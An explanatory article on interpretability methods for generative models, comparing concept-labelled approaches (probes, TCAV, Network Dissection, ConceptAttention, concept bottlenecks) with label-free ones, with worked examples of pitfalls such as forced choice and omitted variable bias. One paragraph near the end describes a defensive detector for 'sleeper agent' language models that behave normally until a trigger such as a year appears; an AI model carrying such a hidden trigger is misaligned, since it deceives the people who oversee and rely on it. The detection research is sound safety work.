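# Interpreting generative models with and without predefined concepts

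## Where human concepts enter the interpretation of a model

A generative model is a neural network that has learned from many examples to produce new ones, such as images or text. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside the network between input and output. In concept-labelled interpretation, they choose human concepts in advance (a colour, a gender, a tone of voice) and search the network for them. In prompt-free interpretation, a term that also has other uses, they let an algorithm extract whatever structure recurs inside the network and then try to work out what it means.

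### Generative models and their activations

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, different lists of random numbers produce different images.

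Engineers train a diffusion model by mixing random noise into real images and having the network predict that noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of a series of steps. Most current versions also take a text prompt. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt as selecting a probability distribution over images, and the noise as selecting one image from that distribution. Its example prompt, "An image of an elf", covers both Christmas helpers and armoured warriors.

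A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, appends it to the text and repeats. Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from this total.

When any of these networks runs, each layer computes numbers, called activations, and passes them on. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, recorded activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model with 24 blocks of layers. For one small image, each block outputs 1,536 numbers for each of 1,024 image patches, which makes about 1.6 million unlabeled numbers per block at each denoising step.

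### Directions and superposition

A list of 1,536 activations, h, is a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights φ, one per coordinate. The projection φᵀh is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and it measures how far the point lies along the direction. Units in the next layer also compute weighted sums, so later layers can easily use any information that varies along a direction.

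Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the linear representation hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, that the projection onto this direction approximates how strongly the concept is present, and that adding a multiple of the direction to the activations shifts the output towards or away from the concept. *SCALEX* (2025) traces the idea to word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. *FreeSliders* (2025) reports that several groups found directions in GANs for a face's pose, age or expression. Barez and colleagues think the hypothesis holds for some concepts but not others, since researchers have also found representations that need several dimensions or depend on nonlinear transformations.

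Early interpretability work looked for meaning in individual neurons, partly because of an old view in neuroscience that the single neuron is the functional unit of the brain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers instead found many "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several kinds of thing. These make a model harder to interpret than it would be if each concept had its own neuron, or coordinate.

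The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several features is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so only the directions have a single meaning each. If one feature is present, the projection onto its own direction is 1 and the projection onto each of the others is −0.5, which a cutoff at zero removes. If two are present together, the projection onto each of their directions is only 0.5, so sharing works best when features are rare. A real layer has far more room, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

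For large language models, this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Concepts and features

A concept is a property that people can describe in words and that an input or output may have, such as "dark green" or "polite". A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations, whether or not anyone has named it. If the activations that produce dark green images differ along some direction from those that produce other images, that direction is a feature, and "dark green" is the concept that someone may use to label it.

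The literature does not use "feature" and "concept" consistently. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Position*. They define a feature as a numerical value and a concept as a characteristic that can be stated in natural language, and they call a feature interpretable if its values track the presence of a single concept. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers, merges the two by defining concepts as "interpretable computational features". Barez and colleagues tie the word "feature" to concepts that humans can interpret, but allow that some concepts have no natural description in human language. So the same unnamed direction is a feature for Peng and colleagues, an unlabelled concept in *Interpreto*'s pipeline, and not yet a feature for Barez and colleagues.

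Features and concepts are worth distinguishing carefully because a person or another model has to interpret a feature to match it to a concept, and that interpretation can be wrong. Defining every feature as a concept leaves no way to describe this error.

### Four points of entry

Human words can enter an analysis through the inputs researchers give the model, the target they search for, the name they give a result, and the score they use to judge it. An example from Yamamoto and colleagues involves all four. A diffusion model receives the prompt "capital letter a", which fixes the subject but leaves the colour, typeface and background open. Partway through denoising, the picture is still a blur, and researchers would like to know what is already settled about it. Yamamoto and colleagues trained an activation decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.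 Their sample question for this prompt is "What color is the capital letter A?", with the answer "Dark green."

The inputs came from 500,000 prompts, with one image for each. Nearly half the prompts came from collections of user requests to image generators, and over a third were captions of existing images. A language model wrote another 77,741, instructed to leave attributes such as hair colour or time of day unspecified. The team discarded prompts with signs of unsafe content. If the image model can draw something that none of these prompts elicits, the recorded activations won't reflect it, and later steps can't recover it.

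The target here is colour, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model that also accepts images, chose to ask about it. For each image, it used the prompt and the finished picture to write and answer two questions of its own. It also answered up to three from a fixed set of 24 general questions, such as how the scene is lit. The instructions for its own questions allowed only ones that every careful viewer would answer alike, and excluded colours between two named colours, emotions not clearly shown and details too small to make out. The decoder was trained on about 2.5 million of the resulting question-answer pairs, but only on subjects that the general questions or GPT-5.6 Luna's own had raised.

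The name "Dark green" comes from the decoder's vocabulary, since activations contain no words, and a range of shades would get the same name. Many other methods search for directions first and name them in a separate step. *SCALEX* argues that directions found without supervision need manual inspection before anyone can say what they mean, which is slow on a large scale. Classifiers can supply the labels instead, but *RankT2I* (2026) criticises an earlier diffusion method because its classifier-defined labels may limit which directions it discovers.

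To produce the score, GPT-5.6 Luna compared 6,000 test answers with reference answers, which it had also written, and with accepted paraphrases. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked its grading against human grading, so a blind spot in the model could affect the questions, the reference answers and the grades.

They tested the decoder at steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step process. Answers about layout and lighting improved little after step 6, whereas answers about colour improved a good deal, rising sharply between steps 6 and 13. This is consistent with the arrangement of a scene settling before its colours. But a wrong answer at step 6 does not prove that the letter's colour is still undecided. As Yamamoto and colleagues note, the information may be missing, or the decoder may be unable to extract it.

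A closed list of options limits the answers the same question can yield. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, also studied details that a prompt leaves open, with prompts such as "a photo of a person". They fixed the options beforehand (for gender, male and female), used an external classifier to assign every generated image to one of them, and trained probes, small classifiers that predict the label from activations. A researcher treating the letter this way might list red, green, blue and black. A dark green letter would then count as green, and a letter built out of flowers would also be assigned a colour, even if the flowers were its striking feature. The word chosen before the search determines both what the researcher looks for and what the result is called. Zaleska and colleagues also used predefined concepts in the inputs. Where the general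 prompt gave too few images of a group, such as old people, they added more specific prompts like "a person with gray hair".

An image model that needs a prompt to run can still be interpreted without a question or a list. Skierś and colleagues generate 10,000 images from one fixed prompt, "A picture of" followed by a subject, so the differences between the images come from the noise. They take pairs of these images and compute how the prompt's numerical form would have to change to move the model's output from one image towards the other. Then they break 10,000 such changes down into recurring directions, which have no names until someone inspects them. For images of the letter, this method might return a direction for colour, another for typeface, and perhaps one that nobody would have thought to ask about.

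A method that starts without a list of attributes can still depend on words elsewhere. In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) also start from a bare prompt, and they want to avoid "projecting our assumptions" onto the model. But they look for the main directions of variation in CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions, so a difference that barely shows up in CLIP is unlikely to become a direction. They then use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to name the directions. To test how well the method covers artistic styles, they compare its output with images generated from a hand-collected list of 4,388 artist names.

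### Three meanings of "prompt-free"

"Prompt-free" can describe the generator. For example, a GAN trained on photographs of faces generates images from random numbers, without a text prompt.

"Prompt-free" can also describe a search in which no text or label specifies what to look for. The method of Skierś and colleagues is prompt-free in this sense, although their generator takes prompts. Conversely, a researcher who sorts the faces from a text-free GAN with a gender classifier uses no prompt but still relies on predefined categories.

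Interpreting a model without predefined concepts can also mean that nobody asks whether its activations represent colour or anything else, even though the result is in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding. However, the describing model does receive a fixed instruction to put the activation into words, and it first learns from text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The style of those summaries, short paragraphs under bold topic headings, persists through the later training.

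From here on, "prompt-free" refers mainly to the search: no text or label specifies what to look for.

### The dispute over lists

Sharkey and colleagues describe the two strategies as finding components for given roles and finding roles for given components. Peng and colleagues distinguish them by whether concepts are the inputs of a study or its outputs. Starting with a list of concepts makes claims testable, since anyone can check whether a probe for gender predicts the labels of new images. But a list can't include concepts nobody has thought of, and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) warns that a fixed set may miss representations the model has formed by itself. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in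 retrospect. A search without a list can find such unexpected structure, but it can also return structure that did not come from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, a popular method for extracting features without labels, to language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from the trained models, although the random networks had learned nothing. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that networks also represent some features more prominently than others, which skews what researchers infer from common analyses.

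## How a model is read with labelled concepts

Methods that use labelled concepts differ in how the label is supplied. Researchers can label examples and fit a classifier to the model's activations, mark the concept with a mask over part of an image, write it into a prompt, or build it into the model before training.

### Probes and concept vectors

To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without a concept, runs the model on them and records the activations h at one layer. A linear probe predicts the label as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where g turns the raw scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights W and the offset b to make the predictions match the labels. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples not used in training. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations at that layer can predict the concept. Low accuracy, like a wrong answer from an activation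 decoder, doesn't prove that the information is absent.

For a yes-or-no concept, W is a single row of weights, which is a direction in activation space called a concept vector. Subtracting the average activations over examples without the concept from the average over examples with it also gives a concept vector, and takes less compute. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (2, 1) over the examples with the concept and (0, 1) over the examples without it. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. The second component is 0 because the second activation has the same average in both groups. The two methods can give different directions, because a classifier's weights also depend on how the examples scatter around their averages.

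A concept vector shows where a concept lies in the activations, but not whether the concept affects the output. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a score to measure this effect, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). They tested it only on image classifiers, but the calculation works for any output that is a single number, such as a language model's score for a possible next token.

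Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) can test whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score. It trains a separate linear classifier to distinguish the first classifier's activations for striped images from those for random images, and takes the vector v perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the striped side. For each zebra photo x, it then computes the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each activation increases. The product S(x) = gradient · v is positive if a small step along v would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive.

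With v = (1, 0), S is the first component of each gradient. If these components are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 for three photos, S is positive for two of them and the TCAV score is 2/3. It would still be 2/3 if the 0.5 were 0.001. The score therefore measures how consistently a small step in the concept's direction raises the output, but not by how much.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

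Kim and colleagues also checked the TCAV score against a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how far each one relied on the picture itself. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance varied for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. People could tell from the maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

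### Decodable information and used information

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the activations. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much the probe contributes. Their real task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

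A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network could memorise almost anything, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They may have done better on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to identify.

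*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind control tasks. It replaces the probe with a prompt to the language model, and this method scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags. The selectivity measure would therefore rank it as the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode a random labelling, which would mean that only the probe could have learned it. If activations can encode one, a high control score doesn't necessarily count against the probe.

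A control is most useful when it tests for a shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on internal states from language models' written-out reasoning to predict whether patching a state (copying it into another run) would succeed. Patching worked more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC measures ranking quality, and guessing scores 0.5.

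Even when a probe is selective, an intervention is needed to find out whether the model uses what the probe detects. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, such as word frequency instead of part of speech.

Amnesic probing removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If w is the probe's direction, the researcher replaces h with h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²)w, which deletes the component of h along w. In the two-activation example, with w = (1, 0), this turns both averages into (0, 1), so they no longer differ. If the model then performs worse at some task, the deleted component probably mattered for that task, but the deletion may also have damaged other concepts. If nothing changes, the model may still have been using the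 information, because it can hold a second copy elsewhere.

Activation patching inserts the information instead. The researcher takes the component along w from a run on an input that contains the concept and puts that component into a run on an input that lacks the concept. If the output shifts towards the concept, the component is enough to cause the shift, at least at the layer and position the researcher chose.

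### Matching units to regions of images

A probe combines all the activations in a layer, whereas *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labelled single units, again in image classifiers. Each unit is one channel of a convolutional layer and produces a coarse map of how strongly it responds at each place in the image. The concept dataset, Broden, combines several image collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials or named whole scenes and textures. It also includes automatically generated colour labels.

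For each unit, they find the level that only 0.5% of its activations across the dataset exceed. They enlarge its map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above that level, which gives a mask M. They then compare M with the labelled mask L for each concept:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

This is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the trees cover 150 and 50 pixels are in both, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its IoU for some concept exceeded 0.04, and labelled it with the concept that had the highest IoU. This cutoff is low, but they report that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors without changing how the networks ranked.

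Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels (compared with 82% of the human ones) because the colours and textures in the Broden dataset matched few of those units well. The method can't recognise a concept that is missing from the dataset.

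Labelling single units makes sense only if they match concepts better than random directions do. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of one layer, which mixes the units together but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so in that network, at least, interpretable concepts were much more common along individual units than along random directions.

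Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, applied the idea to generators. Nobody has labelled the images a GAN makes, so a separate segmentation network outlined the objects in them. They point out that every visible object is trivially decodable from a layer's activations, because the rest of the generator computes the picture from those activations. They therefore asked whether a small set of units accounts for each kind of object. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables varied in colour and material and were seen from different viewpoints.

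A unit that is active where trees appear in an image does not necessarily cause the GAN to generate them. Bau and colleagues therefore searched for sets of units with a large average causal effect, which is the amount of an object in the image when they force the units on, minus the amount when they set them to zero. Setting 20 of 512 units to zero removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on which 20 they chose. The same method made tables and chairs smaller but rarely removed them. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the GAN has learned that scenes of that type always contain it.

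Forcing on the same 20 "door" units produced doors that fitted each building in size, material and style, but produced no door in the sky or on a tree. Overlap scores could not have revealed this. Later layers evidently suppress the signal where a door doesn't belong.

For a generator of living rooms, human annotators agreed on a word for 201 of 512 units, but the automatic method confidently labelled only 154 of these. One unit it missed responded to the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation network had no label. The annotators may have been misled about another unit. They called it "sofa" after viewing its 20 strongest images, whereas the automatic method, which used 1,000 images, found many ceilings and called it "ceiling".

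The most useful units for repairing a GAN had no label. Bau and colleagues looked through the images that activated each unit most strongly and, in about ten minutes, found 20 units associated with visible flaws. Setting these units to zero improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 43.2 to 27.1. Doing the same to 20 random units had no effect.

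### Labels in the prompt

A researcher can write the concept into the prompt of a text-to-image model. The simplest test is to generate two images from the same starting noise, with prompts that differ in one word, and compare them. The comparison shows what the word changes in the finished image, but not when during denoising the change becomes possible or impossible.

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, measured how late a concept can be added to the prompt and still appear in the image. They start denoising with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", switch at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person", and let the model finish. They then use a vision-language model to check whether the person in the image is old. Repeating this with 100 different starting noises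 at every step gives a curve of the probability that the concept appears in the image if it enters the prompt at that step.

They did this for about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour locked in early, so a late switch had little effect. Age and gender typically locked in around the middle, and accessories later still. In Stable Diffusion XL, an accessory still appeared half the time if the switch came 59% of the way through, but in the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 the switch had to come at 47% for the same result. The timing also depended on context, since the model could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, but the reverse was true for a teenager.

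These curves show how long a new prompt can still change an attribute, whereas the activation decoder of Yamamoto and colleagues shows when someone can read the attribute from the activations. An attribute could be readable well before it is fixed.

The curves also depend on which images go into them. Some concepts appear unprompted, such as mountains in "a landscape". Sammani and colleagues discard the starting noises that produce the concept under the base prompt, and if too few are left, they steer the model away from the concept. For a very common concept, the curve therefore describes unusual images. Rewording the prompts shifted the curves slightly but preserved their overall shape, and four vision-language models gave similar results for animals. These models may be less reliable for other concepts. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) asked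 vision-language models which of two images was redder, and for two of the models tested, the answer could depend on the order of the images. Judging whether an image contains a cat is easier than comparing redness, but judging season or ethnicity may not be.

Since the method changes only the prompt, it can show when a concept locks in but not which activations are responsible.

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, wanted to know what a concept consists of for a diffusion model. They argue that TCAV and similar methods don't transfer easily to generators, because they measure changes in a prediction. Their method, Conceptor, describes a concept as a weighted mixture of words:

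1. Stable Diffusion generates 100 images from a prompt such as "a president".
2. A small neural network assigns a weight of zero or more to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary of the model's text encoder, the part that converts prompts into numbers.
3. The weighted sum of the tokens' vectors, w* = Σ αᵢwᵢ, serves as an invented word.
4. Training adjusts the weights until Stable Diffusion, given the invented word as its prompt, can denoise the 100 images. A penalty encourages the 50 heaviest tokens to account for nearly all of the sum.

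The result is a list of 50 weighted words. The list for "a rapper" includes Tupac and Drake. The list for "a president" includes Trump, and when Chefer and colleagues removed that word from the mixture, the man in the picture began to resemble Obama. For "a crane", lowering the weight of "stork" changed the shape of the machine. The list for "secretary" includes "wife" and "girl", which suggests a bias that someone might not notice by looking at the images.

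The researcher names the concept to explain, but nobody chooses the words that explain it, except by limiting them to the vocabulary. The lists were fairly stable, and 72–80% of the top ten words recurred across three sets of images and starting points. Images from the invented words were also close to the originals, with a Fréchet distance of 9.8, compared with 7.1 between two sets of original images and 18.2 for the best alternative method.

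This shows that the mixture is enough to produce similar pictures, but not that Stable Diffusion combines Obama and Trump when it processes the word "president", because the removals changed the invented word and not how the model processes the real one. The words in a list can also mean something unexpected. On its own, "link" produces a video game character, but in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a span between the two sides. Since each element is a single token, a phrase like "palm tree" can't appear as one item.

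### Models with the concepts built in

A concept bottleneck builds the labels into the model from the start, whereas the methods above all examine a model after training. The network first computes a score for each concept on a fixed list, then computes its output from those scores alone. If the output strictly depends on nothing else, the information that can be decoded is the same as the information the network uses, and a user can change the output by overwriting a score.

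A strict bottleneck, which passes on only the listed concepts, loses any information the list omits. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. The strict bottleneck's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a side channel that carried other information past the concepts closed most of the gap, but the concepts then no longer accounted for everything the model did.

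The largest public model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8.4 billion parameters, about 33,000 labelled concepts and about 101,000 that it learned without labels. According to Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), users can trace each generated token to concepts, the input and the training data, and can strengthen or suppress concepts without retraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports average benchmark results within about 10% of open models of similar size, whose training used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

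Steerling-8B was designed around a list of concepts, but it also learned others without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some of them, including British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode characters.

Barbiero and colleagues examined how many of the labelled concepts matter to Steerling-8B's predictions. They measured how small changes in the model's representation of the input affect the internal state that determines the next token, and how much of that effect the K most active concepts account for. A score of 0 means the concepts account for all of the effect, and 1 means they account for none. The score fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or about 1.5% of the labelled ones. For comparison, they tested the written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, as an explanation of its answers, and the reasoning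 scored above 0.8.

This is good evidence that the labelled concepts are part of the computation. But the analysis left out the 101,000 unlabelled concepts, so it can't show how much of the model's normal behaviour depends on the labelled ones. Five hundred concepts is also far more than a person can check for each word. When Barbiero and colleagues switched off all but the 16 most active concepts, the state depended on exactly those 16, but the predictions got worse.

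Access to a model's concepts doesn't guarantee that anyone can fix its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) overwrote Steerling-8B's concept scores with chosen values and used probes to examine all 28 layers of an ordinary Qwen model. It concludes that such methods can't correct the models' errors, even though the internal representations are nearly perfect.

### Reasons to start from labels

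Besides making a hypothesis testable, labelled examples provide an error rate, which is harder to define for a direction nobody has named.

Applying the same list of concepts to several models also makes it possible to compare them by counting how many of the concepts match a unit in each. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues compared three versions of one GAN this way. Giving the discriminator statistics about whole batches of images increased by more than 40% the number of different objects, parts and materials that matched a unit.

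Labels are most useful when someone already knows which problems to look for. Kim and colleagues studied a classifier that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 was raising the score for grade 1. A doctor who saw this result said she would want to tell the model to give that type of aneurysm less importance.

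Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular year. The detector uses the difference between the mean activations of two groups of examples as a direction. In one group, the assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and in the other it answers no. Neither group contains the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet projecting activations onto this direction identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this works because the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would separate triggered inputs from normal ones. If so, the detector can still flag triggered inputs, but its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents danger along that direction.

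## How the choice of concepts changes the conclusion

Unlike the sleeper-agent detector, most studies of a model's internals depend on correctly naming what they find. The name can be wrong because the right concept is missing from the researcher's list, because a listed concept only occurs alongside the one the model uses, or because the labelled examples differ in an unintended way. The output can look equally convincing in each case, and a test that exposes one error may miss the others.

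### Forced choice

Some methods have to assign everything to something on the list. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, introduced a method that makes heat maps of where concepts appear in an image. It uses the internals of Flux, a text-to-image diffusion model built as a transformer. The user supplies a list of single words, such as "dragon" and "sky", and the method works as follows:

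1. A text encoder turns each listed word into a vector.
2. The word vectors pass through Flux's layers alongside the image patches. At each layer they take in information from the patches and from one another. The patches take in nothing from them, so the list doesn't alter the picture.
3. Multiplying a patch's output vector by a word's output vector gives a score for that patch and word.
4. A softmax function turns the scores into shares, which the method averages over several layers.

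The formula for one layer is φ = softmax(oₓo_cᵀ), where oₓ holds the patches' vectors and o_c the words' vectors. The product oₓo_cᵀ has one row per patch and one column per word. Helbling and colleagues describe the softmax as pixelwise, so each patch's shares for the listed words add up to 1. The share of word i is exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the patch's score for word j.

A patch that shows part of a kite might score 3.0 for "kite", 1.0 for "sky" and 0.2 for "grass". The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.2, so "kite" gets a share of 0.84, "sky" 0.11 and "grass" 0.05. If the user deletes "kite" from the list and the other scores stay the same, the share for "sky" rises to 2.7 / (2.7 + 1.2), or 0.69. The heat map now shows a fairly high share for "sky" where there is a kite, although the image and the image model are unchanged.

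Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If "sky" scored −5.0 and "grass" −5.8, "sky" would still get a share of 0.69. The share therefore can't show whether any word on the list fits the patch.

A simple test is to delete the winning word and see whether another takes its place. It also helps to look at the scores before the softmax. When Helbling and colleagues left the softmax out, the overlap between their maps and human outlines (mean IoU) fell only from 71.0% to 65.0%, so the raw scores already contain most of the information about location. But the raw scores also depend on the list, because the word vectors exchange information, so deleting "kite" could change the raw score for "sky". They suspect that this exchange helps the concepts "repel from each other". Without it, the overlap fell to 62.0%.

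One remedy is to add a "none of these" entry with a fixed score. If that score were 2.0 in the example without "kite", "none of these" would get 0.65 and "sky" would get 0.24. Researchers would have to choose the fixed score using patches whose contents they already know. Network Dissection similarly gives no label to a unit whose overlap with every concept is below its cutoff.

ConceptAttention outperformed 11 other methods on a standard set of 4,276 images. Helbling and colleagues assumed that the main object in each image was known and put it on the list, together with fixed background words such as "background", "grass" and "sky". The results show that the method locates an object well when the user has named it, but the test didn't measure the effect of leaving a word off the list.

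A list can also leave out a whole kind of concept. For a picture of a hot air balloon over a lake, Helbling and colleagues listed "balloon", "sun", "sky", "mountain", "clouds" and "water", all objects. Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* that earlier maps of this type mainly targeted objects. Video models also have to turn words for motion into movement, and a list of nouns would not reveal how they do that.

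### Omitted concepts

Leaving a concept off the list can also distort the results for the concepts that remain. Suppose a language model predicts the star rating of a restaurant review, and its output is 2a, where a measures how much the review praises the food. A researcher's list contains only b, which measures how much the review praises the service. Both a and b have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6 because restaurants with good food often have good service.

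The researcher fits a straight line that predicts the output from b. Its slope is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, the covariance of b with the output divided by the variance of b. Service appears to matter a good deal, although the model doesn't use it. With both concepts in the regression, the coefficients would be 2 for food and 0 for service.

Economists call this omitted variable bias. *Long Story Short* (2021) defines it, for linear models, as the difference between the coefficients from a "short" regression without the unobserved variables and a "long" one with them. In the example, the difference is 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. The same bias can also hide a concept the model uses. If the output were 2a − 1.2b, the short regression would give service a coefficient of −1.2 + 1.2 = 0.

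Poor fit is an unreliable warning sign. In the original example, service accounts for only 36% of the variation in the output. If the correlation were 0.95, service would account for 90%, and its coefficient would be 1.9.

An intervention on b exposes the mistake. The researcher rewrites the sentence about the service from a complaint into praise, leaves the sentences about the food alone, and runs the model again. The regression predicts that the output will rise by 1.2 for each standard deviation increase in b, but the output doesn't change.

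This works only if the intervention does not change *a*. Suppose the researcher instead derives a concept vector for good service by comparing ordinary reviews that praise the service with ones that criticise it, then adds that vector to the activations. The reviews that praise the service also praise the food more. If the model stores food and service as separate activations, the vector therefore contains about 0.6 units of food for each unit of service. Adding it raises the output by 1.2, which seems to confirm the wrong conclusion.

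Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, tested how omitting concepts affects explanation methods. Their dataset began with 2,299 restaurant reviews, which people edited to change one thing at a time, such as the verdict on the food, and it grew to 15,089 texts. The texts are labeled for food, service, ambiance and noise. Gao and Chen trained the language models BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3 to classify the reviews by rating, then hid one or two of the four concepts from several explanation methods and compared each method's estimates with how the edits changed the models' outputs. For BERT, a regression on the remaining concepts had an average error of 1.10 with one concept hidden and 1.29 with two. For Llama 3, the errors were 0.90 and 0.95.

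The remedy is to add "pseudo-concepts" to the regression. These come from the language model's activations after everything the listed concepts can predict linearly has been removed. The errors fell to 0.99 and 1.02 for BERT and to 0.78 and 0.82 for Llama 3.

This probably doesn't correct the bias itself. In the example, the pseudo-concept would be the part of food that service can't predict, a − 0.6b. The least-squares fit for the output 2a would then be 1.2b + 2(a − 0.6b), so the coefficient for service would still be 1.2. Adding any variable that is uncorrelated with the listed ones leaves their coefficients unchanged. The improvement may have come from how Gao and Chen estimate an effect. They change the concept's value in the fitted equation and subtract the model's actual output for the original review from the result. An equation that fits each review better therefore gives smaller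 errors, even if its coefficients are biased.

In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) adapted a two-stage regression from the instrumental-variables literature to remove confounding information from the concepts. They report that the method also works when the list of concepts is incomplete. In general, though, the data can't identify the effect of an unmeasured concept without further assumptions. Rewriting the reviews takes more work, but it measures the effect directly.

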